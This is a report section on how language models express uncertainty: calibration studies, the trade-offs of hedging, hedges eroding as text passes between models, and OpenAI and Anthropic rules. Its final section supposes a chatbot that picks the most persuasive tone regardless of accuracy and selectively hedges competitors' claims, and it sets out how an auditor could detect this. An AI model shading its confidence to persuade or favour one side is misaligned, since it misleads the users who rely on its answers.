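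At least one leading model can choose suitable words for a probability it is given. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and had them choose from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They scored each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and its choices were on average within 8 points of the values that experts attach to these phrases. But when it had to describe how firm a forecast was, it scored only 0.37, because it mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". So this model's main difficulty in hedging its own answers is probably estimating how likely they are to be right, rather than choosing the words.

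That difficulty may be hard to remove. Yona and colleagues review attempts to use a model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For realistic factual questions, it is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with a value of 0.71 gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it also has to withhold 52% of its right answers.

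The same trade-off applies if the model hedges those answers instead. Out of 100 questions, it would hedge 20 wrong answers and 39 right ones:

20 / (20 + 39) ≈ 34% precision.

Assuming readers react as they did in the puzzle study, this is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least 4.5 times as harmful as losing a right answer. At the top of the range, 0.85, the model would hedge 21 right answers, and the minimum ratio would fall to about 2.4. Hedging is still better than withholding, because some readers will accept a hedged right answer.

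Telling a model to hedge may not help. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), asking Mistral 7B, a small open model, for hedged answers raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.251 in one test. Rewriting its answers afterwards to match a separate confidence estimate lowered the error to about 0.12. Training can also help. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average score of 0.82 for a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. That score uses a variant of the 0.5-to-1 measure, so it isn't directly comparable with the leading models' 0.5 to 0.7.

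Developers who try either method need to check the tone of thousands of answers, which is too many for human raters. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive short answers sounded, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88. That is high enough to follow trends, but the ratings could still be consistently too high or too low.

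Even a model whose wording matched its internal confidence perfectly would sometimes have high confidence in a wrong answer and state it without hedging. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes. Only improving the model's knowledge can make them less common.

### Hedges lost between models

A well-chosen hedge also has to stay in the text until someone reads it. One model may summarise a document, a second may use the summary in a report, and a third may answer questions about the report. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, simulated such a chain by having Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on a text 100 times, instructing it each time to share the important parts. They used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that had the same content but ranged in wording from "speculative" to "mathematical fact".

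The texts became much more alike in assertiveness, starting between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and ending close to 4.4. The most hedged texts rose by up to 1.8 points, and the emphatic ones fell by up to 2.6. Few real chains have 100 steps, but hedges can disappear much sooner. In a separate test with a news article, hedged phrases had a half-life of one step.

About 200 people then read either the original versions of a hedged and an emphatic text or the versions from the end of the chain, which the model had rewritten once more for human readers. They rated them from 1 to 7:

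| Rating | Hedged text: original → relayed | Emphatic text: original → relayed |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 → 4.42 | 3.42 → 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 → 4.32 | 3.62 → 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 → 4.74 | 3.65 → 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 → 2.53 | 3.33 → 3.33 |

People found both texts more credible after the relay, even though the claims were no better supported. The higher ratings fit the idea that readers prefer a middling tone, but the model may also have made the texts clearer or smoother. However, the relayed texts didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners.

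When an answer passes through several models, developers can keep its hedges from being lost by having each model pass on a confidence estimate in a separate field, with an instruction to copy it unchanged. The last model can then choose wording that matches the estimate. This works only if the first estimate is sound.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have.

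OpenAI's ranking is consistent with the break-even calculation on what hedging gains and loses, but it doesn't show how large those gains and losses are. Two developers could accept the ranking and still choose very different thresholds if one thinks a confident error is slightly worse than a hedged one and the other thinks it is far worse. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply to a single answer because it depends on the model's own confidence, so applying it doesn't require knowing the truth. However, a model could follow the rule perfectly and still state a mistaken belief as plain fact.

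### Choosing a tone to persuade

A company that runs a chatbot could ignore accuracy and choose whichever tone persuades users most. In Wu and colleagues' results, that was the plain tone, which models also use by default. The choice would be almost impossible to notice, because a false statement in a plain tone contains no "undoubtedly" to make a reader suspicious or trigger a filter. It could also do considerable harm, since Claude's arguments for wrong answers made quiz takers less accurate.

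Selective hedging would be subtler. Suppose two blenders are equally quiet, and a shop's chatbot says its own brand "is quiet" and a rival's "may be quiet". Neither sentence is false, but based on Wu and colleagues' averages, the unhedged one would move readers about 5 points further than the hedged one.

A single conversation can't reveal this kind of bias, because any one hedge might reflect real uncertainty. An auditor would need many pairs of equally well-supported claims, one favouring the company and one favouring a competitor, and would compare how often the chatbot hedges each kind. If it hedged 10% of the claims favouring the company and 20% of those favouring a competitor, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
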